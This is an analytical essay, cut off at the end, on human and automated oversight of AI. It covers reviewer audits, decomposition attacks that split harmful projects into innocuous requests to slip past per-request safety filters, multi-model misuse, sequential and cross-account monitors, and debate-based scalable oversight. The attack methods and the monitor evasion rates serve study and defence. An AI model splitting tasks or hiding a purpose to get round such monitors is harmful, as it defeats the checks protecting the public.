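Cigna's doctors fit the description of a crumple zone only in part. They had not designed the system, and each month they received a scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. But they were licensed professionals who signed medical decisions, and the patients sued the company, not the doctors. Calling every reviewer a crumple zone would also excuse people who had the power to stop a bad decision and didn't use it.

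Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 such policies. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring it makes flawed tools look acceptable, because an agency can point to the human whenever somebody objects. He would require agencies to show, before using a tool, that it is suitable for the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public could then review the agency's case.

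The Allegheny study is a partial reply to Green, since its staff did notice wrong scores, but it is also the kind of evidence his proposal would have agencies produce. A stronger reply is that weak review may be better than none. Van Terheyden got his money because his plan let an outside doctor reconsider the case, and a rule requiring prior proof that such reviews work might have left him with the software's answer. Agencies would also find it hard to prove that reviewers can correct a tool they haven't used yet. A trial run could supply some of that proof if the agency knew what to measure.

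### Testing whether a review is real

The override rate, the share of recommendations that a reviewer rejects, is the easiest thing to measure. A rate of zero over thousands of cases would be suspicious, but most other rates are hard to interpret. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A perfect reviewer rejects those 50, while a reviewer who rejects 50 at random catches two or three of the wrong ones and rejects about 47 correct ones. Both have an override rate of 5%, so an employer could meet a legal minimum rate with either reviewer. The rate also leaves out people the reviewer never sees, like the 980.

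Auditors can find out whether a reviewer rejects the right cases by planting recommendations they know are wrong. If the manager catches 12 of 20, her estimated success rate is 60%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and a reviewer who expects a test may be unusually careful. The auditors also have to reverse any planted error that gets through before it harms a real applicant.

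Planted errors would not have revealed the problem in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, because the candidates the AI favoured were qualified. To detect that kind of influence, auditors would have to vary the AI's preference across many invented applications, as the researchers did, and see whether people's choices changed with it.

Another option is blind review, Colorado's example of recording a judgement before seeing the AI's output. It can distinguish two reviewers with identical override rates:

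| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 200 | 200 |
| First judgement differed from the AI's | 50 | 5 |
| Kept the first judgement | 5 | 5 |
| Override rate | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 90% | 0% |

Reviewer B mostly agrees with the AI independently, while reviewer A usually defers to it. A may be right to defer if the AI detected things A missed, so the auditors would also need a way to establish which answer was correct. Recording a judgement twice takes time, and a hurried reviewer may write down anything the first time.

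The manager's first judgement also isn't independent of the pipeline if she bases it on a file the pipeline wrote. If she reads the summariser's page about Ruth before seeing any score, she still won't learn about the forklift licence. The company would have to give her some complete CVs without scores, including a random sample from the 980 rejected. If she read 50 CVs from that sample and found nobody worth interviewing, the share of the 980 worth interviewing would probably be below 6%, which could still mean more than 50 people.

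## How can harmless-looking requests add up to a harmful one?

A company that offers an AI model to the public usually screens requests and replies with a safety filter, often a smaller model trained to recognise harmful content. A filter that classifies each request separately is a component-level check. Like a test of the mapping tool that sorted applicants by distance, it cannot show what the output is for. Someone who splits a harmful project into requests with ordinary uses is the decomposer of a pipeline, and the project can go ahead even if the filter classifies every request correctly.

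Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, measured this with DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks for AI agents. Six of the seven agents they tested refused 88% to 96% of the tasks when given them whole. Given the same tasks in pieces, with no memory of the earlier pieces, those six refused at least one piece in only 6% to 17% of tasks. The seventh agent's refusal rate fell from 24% to 2%. Three safety filters that judged the pieces one by one labelled about 97% of them harmless. The researchers checked a sample of 150 pieces and agreed with each filter on at least 94% of them, so the filters' labels were mostly right.

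The tasks had six pieces on average. A filter that flagged 3% of pieces at random would flag something in about 17% of six-piece tasks. Honest users also send requests in sequences, so the same filter would interrupt about 17% of their six-step jobs. A stricter filter would catch more harmful tasks but would also interrupt more honest users.

### Harm as a gain in knowledge

Most safety tests look for an objectionable reply. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, instead measure how much a set of replies raises a person's confidence in the right answer to a dangerous question. If that confidence is *p* before the replies and *p′* after them, then

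leakage = *p′* × log(*p′* / *p*)

The logarithm is base 2, so the result is in bits, the unit used earlier for the coins. Multiplying by *p′* makes a rise from 10% to 90% count as about 2.85 bits and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% as about 0.03. The logarithm alone would treat the two rises as equal, because both multiply confidence by nine, even though someone at 0.9% still knows almost nothing.

Suppose a dangerous question has 16 equally likely answers, and each of four harmless-looking replies rules out half of those that remain:

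| Replies so far | Confidence in the right answer | Total leakage (bits) | Added by the latest reply (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 8 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 1 in 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 4 | Certain | 4 | 2.5 |

After four replies the person knows the answer, although no single reply stated it.

Glukhov and colleagues propose that providers limit the average leakage from any one reply to a small amount, ε, for every kind of asker the provider needs to consider. They prove that *k* replies can then leak at most *k*ε, plus a term for how much the replies depend on one another given what the asker knew at the start. That term is zero if, for example, the model always gives the same reply to the same question.

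The limit ε has to hold for every kind of asker. In the table, one reply gives a beginner only 0.125 bits, so a provider that tested its filter on beginners might expect four replies to leak 0.5 bits. But the same kind of reply gives 1 bit to someone who has already narrowed the answer to two possibilities. That makes ε 1 and the bound for four replies 4 bits, which is exactly what leaked. To keep the total below 1 bit over 100 replies, the provider would have to keep each reply below 0.01 bits.

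A limit that strict would also make the model less useful. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the information an honest user gets from a reply is at most ε plus two other amounts. The first is how uncertain someone who already had the dangerous knowledge would still be about the honest user's question. The second is how far the reply pushes a malicious asker towards permitted answers. An engineer checking her own program for a security flaw wants the same fact as an intruder, so the first amount is close to zero, and a filter that withholds the fact from the intruder will usually withhold it from her too. Someone asking for a bread recipe loses little, because knowing about the flaw would not reduce their uncertainty about the recipe.

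Privacy researchers learned a similar lesson earlier. Organisations used to remove names from datasets before publishing them, until researchers identified people by combining several sources. The response was differential privacy, which adds noise to limit how much any one person's data can affect what an organisation releases.

Providers would struggle to apply the leakage measure directly, because they don't know what their users already believe. Glukhov and colleagues could calculate it because they used an AI model as the asker and 744 multiple-choice questions with known answers. The measure is therefore more useful for testing a filter in advance than for deciding whether to answer a particular person.

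### Two models that each pass

Developers usually test only their own models, so they can miss harm that comes from combining models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2025) shows how this can happen. Suppose one developer finds that its capable model refuses harmful tasks, and another finds that its weak model, which has no safeguards, cannot complete them. Both models pass their tests, but a person with access to both can split up a harmful task, giving the capable model the difficult parts that look harmless and the weak model the easier parts that the capable model would refuse.

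Jones and colleagues found that pairs of models had much higher success rates than either model alone across several kinds of harmful output, sometimes ten times as high. The capable model never had to produce anything harmful. Testing that model alone was still worthwhile, since a capable model that complied with harmful requests would be more dangerous, but the result does not establish what people can do by combining it with other models.

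Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) note in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that leading models did not refuse the example tasks behind this evidence when asked directly. The examples therefore show that two models can do more together, but not that combining them gets around a refusal.

### Monitors that read more than one request

When a harmful purpose appears only across a series of requests, a provider can use a monitor that reads them together. In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2025) built the DecomposedHarm dataset, which contains 4,634 tasks, each with a divided version. Their monitor is a small model that judges all the requests so far each time a new one arrives. Its defence success rate was 93%, better than baselines such as OpenAI's o3-mini, and it cut costs by 90% and delay by 50%. The researchers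 called the problem "surprisingly easy", and the monitor remained effective when they tried to evade it.

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) later turned 1,165 of the same sequences, half of them harmless, into full records of an agent at work. When each monitor was allowed to flag up to 10% of the harmless runs, one that read everything so far caught 96% of the harmful runs, and one that read only the agent's current message caught 78%. The 78% is high for a component-level check. One likely reason is that the monitor judged the agent's actions, which may reveal a purpose that can't be seen in the requests.

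Pramod and colleagues then counted a flag as well timed only if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal. The best monitor's flags were well timed in 50% of harmful runs, compared with 17% for the monitor that read everything. Almost all the mistimed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps. An early flag does prevent the harm, but the monitor may be reacting to a topic and may flag an honest user too.

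Neither monitor connects one conversation with the next. Brown and colleagues built Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses in 2025 to test monitors that do. A "stateful" monitor stores earlier queries. They wanted questions that capable models refuse and weak models get wrong. About 1% of their candidates qualified, leaving 50 questions in biology and some in cybersecurity.

A monitor's score is the chance that it rates a random harmful case as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. A standard filter that read single queries scored 0.60, or 0.76 after training on examples. The stateful version kept up to 30 of a user's most suspicious queries and read them together. This raised the trained filter's score only to 0.79, but raised a larger model's from 0.71 to 0.86. The memory seems to help most when the model reading it is good at connecting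 the queries.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to many accounts. An ordinary monitor first scores each request, and a program groups it with similar requests from other users. Once a group's accumulated suspicion is high enough, a language model reads its most suspicious requests together. Few requests reach this last step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

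| Test | Caught with the narrower view | Caught with the wider view |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation (Pramod and colleagues) | 78%, with up to 10% false alarms | 96%, with up to 10% false alarms |
| Many accounts, 10 harmless conversations for each harmful one (Brown and colleagues, 2026) | 75%, with 2.7% false alarms | 81–87%, with 2.4–3.1% false alarms |
| Many accounts, 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one (Brown and colleagues, 2026) | 55%, with 1.5% false alarms | 66%, with 1.5% false alarms |

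The wider view helped in every test, but in the tests with many accounts its advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew. A real service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. The traffic was also simulated. The researchers say that their monitor does not solve the problem and that someone who works hard enough at hiding a project can still complete part of it.

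### False alarms, privacy and separate providers

Suppose a service handles a million agent runs, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that catches 96% of harmful runs and flags 10% of harmless ones will raise 96 correct alarms and about 100,000 false ones. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, it would raise about 15,000 false alarms. Security engineers and biologists would probably set off more than their share of these, because their ordinary work resembles the misuse the monitor is meant to catch.

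Monitors can also raise an alarm when a model's own safeguards have already worked. Pramod and colleagues made versions of the harmful runs in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. With most of the models tested, monitors that were supposed to judge only the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these versions. A provider may want to know about the request, but blocking the conversation after the refusal prevents no further harm.

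Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a surveillance mechanism. To track users over time, a provider must store their queries and link them to a person, and to look across accounts, it must compare strangers' conversations. Keeping only the 30 most suspicious queries reduces the amount stored, but that list could be very damaging to an innocent person if it leaked, because it would omit their ordinary queries.

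A monitor that tracks users also needs to know who they are. In their 2025 paper, Brown and colleagues acknowledge that people can change accounts, but say that this takes effort and may leave traces. They suggest that providers could check identities or payment details more strictly, as banks do. Such checks would make tracking more reliable, but would also take anonymity away from honest users who have good reasons to want it.

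Identity checks at one company cannot reveal what a person asks another company's model, or a model on their own computer. In the leakage bound, *k* has to include replies from all of these sources, but each provider can count only its own. Firms could warn each other about accounts or patterns of misuse without exchanging conversations. But to run a monitor like the 2026 one across several firms, they would have to pool much more information about their users.

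### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company, which develops the Claude models, detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. It presented tasks to Claude as routine technical work, and each looked legitimate in isolation. The attackers also lied about what the work was for.

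Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people intervened at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign. Influence was divided differently from the work. People chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, and made the final decision about which data to take. If the system would have stopped without an approval, everything after that approval depended on it, even if it took only a few minutes.

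According to Anthropic, the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Its investigators spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as they identified them. The case supports monitoring across sessions, although it worked here only after the campaign was under way. Anthropic also acknowledged that it could see only how the group used Claude.

Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, responded to the report by accusing Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to scare people into regulating open-source models out of existence, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reported doubts about how autonomous the operation was. CyberScoop reported that Jacob Klein of Anthropic said he could not disclose all the evidence pointing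 to China.

Outsiders can check little of Anthropic's account because its 13-page report contains no network addresses, file signatures or similar traces of the attack. Anthropic also had to correct its public summary, which first described thousands of requests per second. The corrected version describes thousands of requests, often several per second. These criticisms mainly concern who was responsible and how much the AI did alone. There is less dispute that the attackers divided the work into innocent-looking tasks, but the public evidence for this also comes from Anthropic.

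### How much did each answer add?

In the example with 16 possible answers, the fourth reply added 2.5 of the 4 bits, or 62.5%, and the first added about 3%. But all four replies were equally good at ruling out answers, and a different order would have given another reply the largest share. Removing any one reply leaves the person with two possibilities and 1.5 bits, a loss of 2.5 bits. If each reply is assigned that loss, the total is 10 bits, although only 4 leaked. A later section covers formulas that divide a joint result without counting any part more than once.

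All of this assumes that the person could not have found the answers elsewhere. If a reply only repeats the first page of a web search, the model contributed nothing by the but-for test, because the person would have learned the same thing without it. In 2025, Brown and colleagues found that web searches and open models without safeguards were enough to solve most existing safety-test tasks. Two leading models also answered more than 99.9% of the questions in the dataset from which Glukhov and colleagues had drawn theirs. Glukhov and colleagues had selected questions that safety filters flagged, but a person might still have been able to get some of the leaked information they measured by asking directly.

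The useful quantity is therefore *uplift*, which Brown and colleagues define as a weak model's success rate with help from a capable model minus its success rate alone. They found substantial uplift on their biology questions and less on the cybersecurity ones. But they had kept only questions that weak models got wrong and capable models could answer, so the gap is partly a result of how they chose the questions. Their results show that uplift is possible, but not how often a real project would benefit from it.

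In DecompBench, a weak model with its safeguards removed refused none of the 253 whole tasks but also completed none of them, so removing that model's safeguards was not enough. However, it was a small model from 2024, and people can now download much better ones. As open models improve, closed models should give people less extra help, at least for tasks that both can do.

The espionage case suggests a limit to the argument from free information. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, so Claude probably gave it little secret knowledge. But Claude did hours of skilled work that needed only minutes of human review, although it sometimes invented results that the attackers then had to check. The leakage formula would miss almost all of this help because it measures what a person learns, not how much work a model does for them. Providers may therefore have more reason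 to watch for long sequences of actions, especially by agents, than to withhold facts found in any textbook.

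## Can a hard judgement be checked piece by piece?

In the previous section, people split up a project so that no filter could detect its purpose. Some AI safety researchers want to split tasks for the opposite reason, so that people can check work that is too long or difficult to judge as a whole. Their general aim, called *scalable oversight*, is to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot judge directly.

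Legal drafting shows why this is hard. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an essay on the theory of such methods, describes how Robert Moses, an unelected New York official, drafted laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power without the legislators who passed them realising it. If an AI drafted a long bill, expert lawyers might find phrases like these, but developers could not afford to have experts read every draft a model produces in training.

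### Thinking in small pieces

According to the *factored cognition* hypothesis, people or models can solve or judge a hard problem by splitting it into many small tasks, each done by someone who sees little of the whole. In a 2018 presentation, the non-profit Ought described a way to test this. Each person gets one question and a short time, such as 15 minutes. They can answer it or pass subquestions to other people, who do the same. Nobody sees the rest of the tree of questions. A question about a whole book contains a link to the book, and each person opens only the part they need.

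Suppose someone wants to know whether Ines, whose experience the parser misread, belonged in the ranker's top 20. The tree might look like this:

| Question | What the person sees | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did Ines belong in the top 20? | Answers to 2, 3 and 4 | Yes, because 81 is more than 78 |
| 2. How many years of warehouse experience does she have? | Answers to 2a and 2b | Seven |
| 2a. Which of her jobs were in warehouses? | Her CV | One, at a parcel depot |
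| 2b. When did she start and leave that job? | Her CV | March 2018 and March 2025 |
| 3. How does the ranker score her with seven years? | The ranker | 81 |
| 4. What did the applicant in 20th place score? | The ranker's list | 78 |

Each answer takes a few minutes, and anyone with the CV can check 2a and 2b. The choice of questions is harder to check. If the person at the top had asked how many years the system recorded for Ines, the correct answer would have been two. The ranker gives her 75 with two years, so the tree's final answer would have been that she did not belong in the top 20, even though every answer below it was right.

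The person at the top also chooses how to combine the answers. If they required a five-point margin to allow for scoring errors, the same answers would lead to "no", because Ines is only three points ahead. As in the contract case with three judges, the rule for combining answers can determine the result.

Ought responded by treating the choice of subquestions as a question in itself. Someone first asks "What approach should we take to this problem?", other people work on that, and somebody else carries out the approach they recommend. People then think more about how to split the problem, but someone still has to decide how to divide the question about approaches.

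Ought pointed out that a tree of this kind can run any algorithm. However, short tasks might not be enough to find the right one. Ought's example of a hard case was a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook. A student who reached that page would have spent weeks learning concepts and getting a feel for what works, and a crowd of people with 15 minutes each would have to replace all of that with written notes.

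### Amplification and debate

Researchers have proposed two main ways to use such trees to train AI. In *iterated amplification*, people use the tree to produce answers for a model to learn from:

1. A person takes a hard question, asks a model some easier subquestions and combines its answers.
2. Developers train the model to give the combined answer directly.
3. The person starts again with the improved model, which can now handle harder subquestions.

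If the person asks three subquestions each time, five rounds replace a tree with 243 questions at the bottom, which nobody ever writes out. This makes oversight harder because the model learns in training to reproduce the tree's answers, not its steps. Checking the steps therefore shows that the training examples were good, but not that the model reasons in the same way. A mistake in an early round can also carry over into all the later ones.

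In *recursive debate*, two models argue and a person judges. Suppose debater A says that Ines did not belong in the top 20. A supports this with three claims: she has two years' experience, the ranker gives someone with that much experience a score of 75, and the applicant in 20th place scored 78. Debater B challenges the claim about experience. A replies that she started at the parcel depot in March 2023. B challenges that date. The judge opens her CV, sees that she started in 2018, and decides for B.

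The judge settled the debate by checking one date. A tree with four levels of subclaims, ten under every claim, would have 10,000 claims at the bottom, and the judge would still check only one. Developers would train both models to win. If false claims are easier to expose than to defend, A should learn to give true answers. A influences the result by choosing the subclaims and B by choosing which one to challenge, so the method depends on B's ability to find a false subclaim.

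### What people could judge from one step

Ought (2020) tested whether people could evaluate an argument when each saw only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then built a case for the claim from subclaims and quotations from the review, even if the claim was false. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step. At least four participants rated each step by estimating how likely its claim was, given the evidence shown with it. Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

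The analysis covered 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with about four steps each. People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the settings that worked best, the step-by-step method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, so it was right 69% of the time.

However, Ought chose those settings after seeing the results, and other settings did much worse. With the setting Ought used to study mistakes, the method accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. It judged 57% of claims correctly, while rejecting every claim would have been correct 51% of the time. The results also did not show whether arguments with a layer of subclaims did better than those that went straight from the quotations to the main claim.

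Participants could sometimes spot a step that the evidence plainly did not support. Nine of the arguments for false claims had a step that got a combined rating below 25%, compared with one of the arguments for true claims. Participants were much worse at noticing missing evidence, which contributed to eight of the nine false acceptances.

In one of these, the claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Both seemed to support the claim, but the reviewer wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could reply only with quotations, and no sentence they could quote pointed out the gap between the subclaims and the claim. The manager had the same problem with Ruth's missing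 forklift licence.

Short quotations also left out context. One false claim, that a film was about high-school activists, was supported by quotations in which the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the clues were scattered through the review and hard to fit into a short quotation. Some true claims failed for a similar reason, because a whole paragraph could make clear that the reviewer admired a film even if no single sentence did.

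Some of these failures came from the format. A second expert who could write "none of this shows that the reviewer cared about the politics" might have prevented the failure in the Chinese example. Ought proposed allowing such replies, along with larger trees and simpler steps, but had not yet tried them. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what people miss when they see only one step than about how well factored cognition could work.

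*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan et al., 2023) reports a different benefit of splitting questions for language models. A model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. For example, it may pick the answer the user hinted at and then write a justification that never mentions the hint. When the researchers made a model answer subquestions in separate contexts, its final answer depended more on the written steps than when it reasoned in one go, though it lost some accuracy. The models are now old, but the explanation still makes sense, because a model cannot follow a hint that it doesn't see when it answers a subquestion. A reader then has more reason to trust that the steps led to the answer, but still has to check whether the steps are right.

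### A million steps without an error

Decomposition has worked best on tasks where each step has one right answer that depends only on what the solver can see at that step, such as the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks one at a time from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

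Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave every move of the puzzle to a separate call to a small language model. Each call received the current position, the previous move and a strategy, and returned the next move and the new position. Their system, MAKER, collected several answers for each move and accepted the first one to lead every other by three votes. It discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, which were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. MAKER completed the puzzle without a wrong move.

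Voting made an enormous difference. If one answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), a vote that needs a lead of *k* picks the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)*ᵏ*)

Suppose the model gets one move in 1,000 wrong. Without voting, its chance of making more than a million correct moves in a row is practically zero. Requiring a lead of three votes for each move raises that chance to about 99.9%. If the model gets one move in 100 wrong, a three-vote lead gives only a 34% chance of a perfect solution, but a four-vote lead gives about 99%.

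MAKER chose each move by agreement among answers, without comparing it with a known solution. This worked because the position and the strategy together determined the right move, so each move could be worked out without knowing the other million. It also worked because the model rarely made the same mistake twice. In two runs of the same 10,000 sample moves, no move went wrong both times. Even so, one move in the full puzzle needed 18 rounds of voting.

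If most answers share the same mistake, voting makes a wrong result more likely. Suppose 60% of answers are wrong in the same way. If the winner needs a lead of three votes, the wrong answer wins 77% of the time. If it needs a lead of ten, the wrong answer wins 98% of the time. Ten copies of a summariser that all treat forklift licences as unimportant would agree on the page that kept Ruth from getting an interview.

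The prompt also gave the models a strategy, so much of the hard thinking was already done. Meyerson and colleagues included it to test whether models could carry out a plan rather than devise one. In early experiments on multiplying large numbers, they had models propose ways to split the problem and vote on them, with promising results. They acknowledge that it is not yet known which important problems people or models can split up like this.

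Meyerson and colleagues also argue that extreme decomposition could make AI safer, because an agent with a tiny task sees and affects very little, and separate agents have less chance to collude. That is plausible for an agent that might pursue its own aims. But small tasks can also hide a harmful project, so safety also depends on who splits the work.

Puzzles like this are unusual because every step has a right answer. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of oversight methods, the evidence for supervising a model's intermediate steps comes mainly from mathematics and programming, and open-ended work by agents often lacks a comparable way to mark a step right or wrong. A later section is about how well people and models find the faulty step in an agent's log.

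### When no step stands out

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, and its conclusion holds only if every step does. If each step independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A careful reader should therefore expect a mistake somewhere, but cannot name a step to object to, because each step is almost certainly right.

Knowing that an argument contains a mistake doesn't help much in finding it. If exactly one of the 100 steps is wrong and it looks like the rest, a reader who checks ten steps has a 10% chance of finding it, and would have to check 95 for a 95% chance. A judge who checks only one step will find nothing wrong 99 times in 100, which is also what the judge would find if the argument were sound.

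Some long arguments for false conclusions contain a faulty step that not even the person who made the argument can feasibly find. Barnes and Christiano called these *obfuscated arguments* in *Debate update* (2020). They had been testing debate with human debaters and judges, and had changed the rules to deal with several kinds of evasion. Dishonest debaters could still often construct obfuscated arguments, and Barnes and Christiano had no rule that stopped them.

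A debater can build such an argument without knowing where the flaw will be. To defend an answer that may be false, they pick a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. They argue that the claim is true and that it supports the answer, then do the same with further claims. If the answer is wrong, ten independent claims like this have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of all being true. The debater has then almost certainly used several false premises, which make a false answer easy to defend, but doesn't know which premises are false.

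Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. An honest debater can show that the number is not prime by running a well-understood test and proving that the test is reliable. A dishonest debater picks some number X and claims, first, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and, second, that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which without knowing something about the factors, and no one has a practical way to find them.

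They doubt that this trick would work, since the honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is much harder than checking the proof. Their physics questions, about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string, were more worrying because nothing similar marked the dishonest arguments out. Honest arguments were also long, and one mistake could ruin them too. In the partly worked-out honest arguments they published, the debaters' largest disagreement about a final step was between roughly 100% and 96%, so a judge would have had to tell those two figures apart.

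An expert who knows the right answer may still be unable to find the flaw in a wrong argument. Barnes and Christiano explain that experts often know things through concepts and instincts built up from many examples. A step-by-step argument for a layperson has to do without these, so its reasoning may be completely different, and the expert may not be able to tell by instinct where it goes wrong. An AI model could be in the same position.

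One way around the problem is to write out the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes *doubly-efficient debate*, in which one debater writes out every step in a form that a human could judge, the other points to a wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the original question. But a model may reach an answer through shortcuts that would take millions of steps to spell out for a person. Recursive debate was supposed to avoid writing out all those steps, but obfuscated arguments take away much of the saving.

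### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what the second debater has to do. In ordinary recursive debate, the critic must find the flaw. In their version, the critic only has to estimate how likely each claim is. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob gives his probability that the true answer is yes.
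2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each possible combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. A random draw using Bob's probabilities supplies an answer to each subclaim, and an agreed rule combines them into an answer to the question. Alice gains points if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
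5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the two of them repeat steps 2 to 4 for it, with higher stakes.
6. At the lowest level, a human judgement takes the place of the random draw.

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says exactly one of the ten is false and each has a 90% chance of being true. This fits his view that the conclusion is false, so Alice can't win points by calling him inconsistent. She picks a subclaim and says 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1 points, but one time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. To gain points on average, she would have to know more than Bob about where the flaw is, which she doesn't in an obfuscated argument.

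The main theorem has two halves, both stated in terms of *d*, the number of levels of splitting, and *ρ*, which measures how sensitive the argument is to errors. Under the first half, if Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim, and makes stable splits (defined below), she earns at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ points on average, however Bob plays. The second half applies to any strategy Alice might use, including obfuscation. Bob has a strategy, using not too much more computation than Alice, that limits her average to that same amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. Against that strategy, an Alice who is right 60% of the time can earn only about 60% of what an honest Alice is guaranteed, so training her to score well should make her more accurate.

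The guarantee applies to the average over many questions, so the judge may still back the wrong debater on any one of them. Under the theorem, a good strategy exists for Bob, but training may not find it. The upper limit on Bob's computation also grows about eightfold with every subclaim added to a split, so Alice must split each question into only a few parts at a time.

### Arguments that survive small errors

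An argument is *stable* if small errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim's answer has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion of a *ρ*-stable argument has at most a *ρ*% chance of being wrong, however the errors are related. A low *ρ* is therefore good:

| Argument | *ρ* | Highest chance of a wrong conclusion if each answer has a 1% chance of error |
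|---|---|---|
| All 100 steps must hold | 100 | 100% |
| Most of 99 studies must support a drug, and 50 do | 50 | 50% |
| Most of 99 studies must support a drug, and 66 do | About 4 | About 4% |

The figure in the first row is higher than the 63% chance of a mistake in the earlier example because the steps in that example were independent. If exactly one of the 100 steps is always wrong, and each is equally likely to be the faulty one, each step has only a 1% chance of error but the conclusion fails every time. In the last row, at least 17 of the 66 favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, and that many errors are much harder to hide.

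An honest Alice who has only an unstable argument will lose points even though she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their protocol cannot distinguish a true unstable argument from a false one, and rejecting both is safer than accepting both. They add that people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements. Mathematical proofs do depend on every step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts of an argument and using debate for the rest.

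Stability was also hard to define correctly. An earlier version of the paper defined it in a way that caused an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who co-wrote the July 2026 version found and fixed the error.

The condition affects what an auditor could learn about the warehouse company's ranker. The claim "Careful readers agree with the ranker about most applicants" is stable if they agree with it on roughly two-thirds of them. The claim "The ranker wrongly rejected none of the 980" is as unstable as a claim about 980 people can be, because one mistake makes it false. An auditor might confirm the first claim through debate, and Ines could still be one of the exceptions. Her case is easy to check with the small tree above, but somebody would first need a reason to pick it out from the other 979.

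*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplified the method and showed that its main limit is hard to avoid. In the paper's protocol, Alice splits a claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Bob calculates the split's sensitivity, *ρ*, and Alice loses at once if it is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter more, and the debate continues from there until a person judges the last one. Bob never needs to know which answer is false. If Alice's claim is false, each round has at least a 1 in *ρ* chance of leading to another false claim or exposing her.

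With *ρ* at 4 and three levels, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, and about 190 debates raise that chance to 95%. By comparison, checking everything at the bottom of the tree would take 970,299 judgements if every claim had 99 subclaims. Unlike the earlier guarantee, this one holds for each question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

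Li and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the number of human judgements needed by any protocol that can ask for them but cannot look inside the process that produces them. For an argument with 100 separate steps that must all hold, a checker needs at least 90 human judgements to be right at least 95% of the time, whether or not the argument is sound. Better debating rules cannot reduce this number without some other source of information, such as knowledge of how the steps are related.

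### Is the problem solved?

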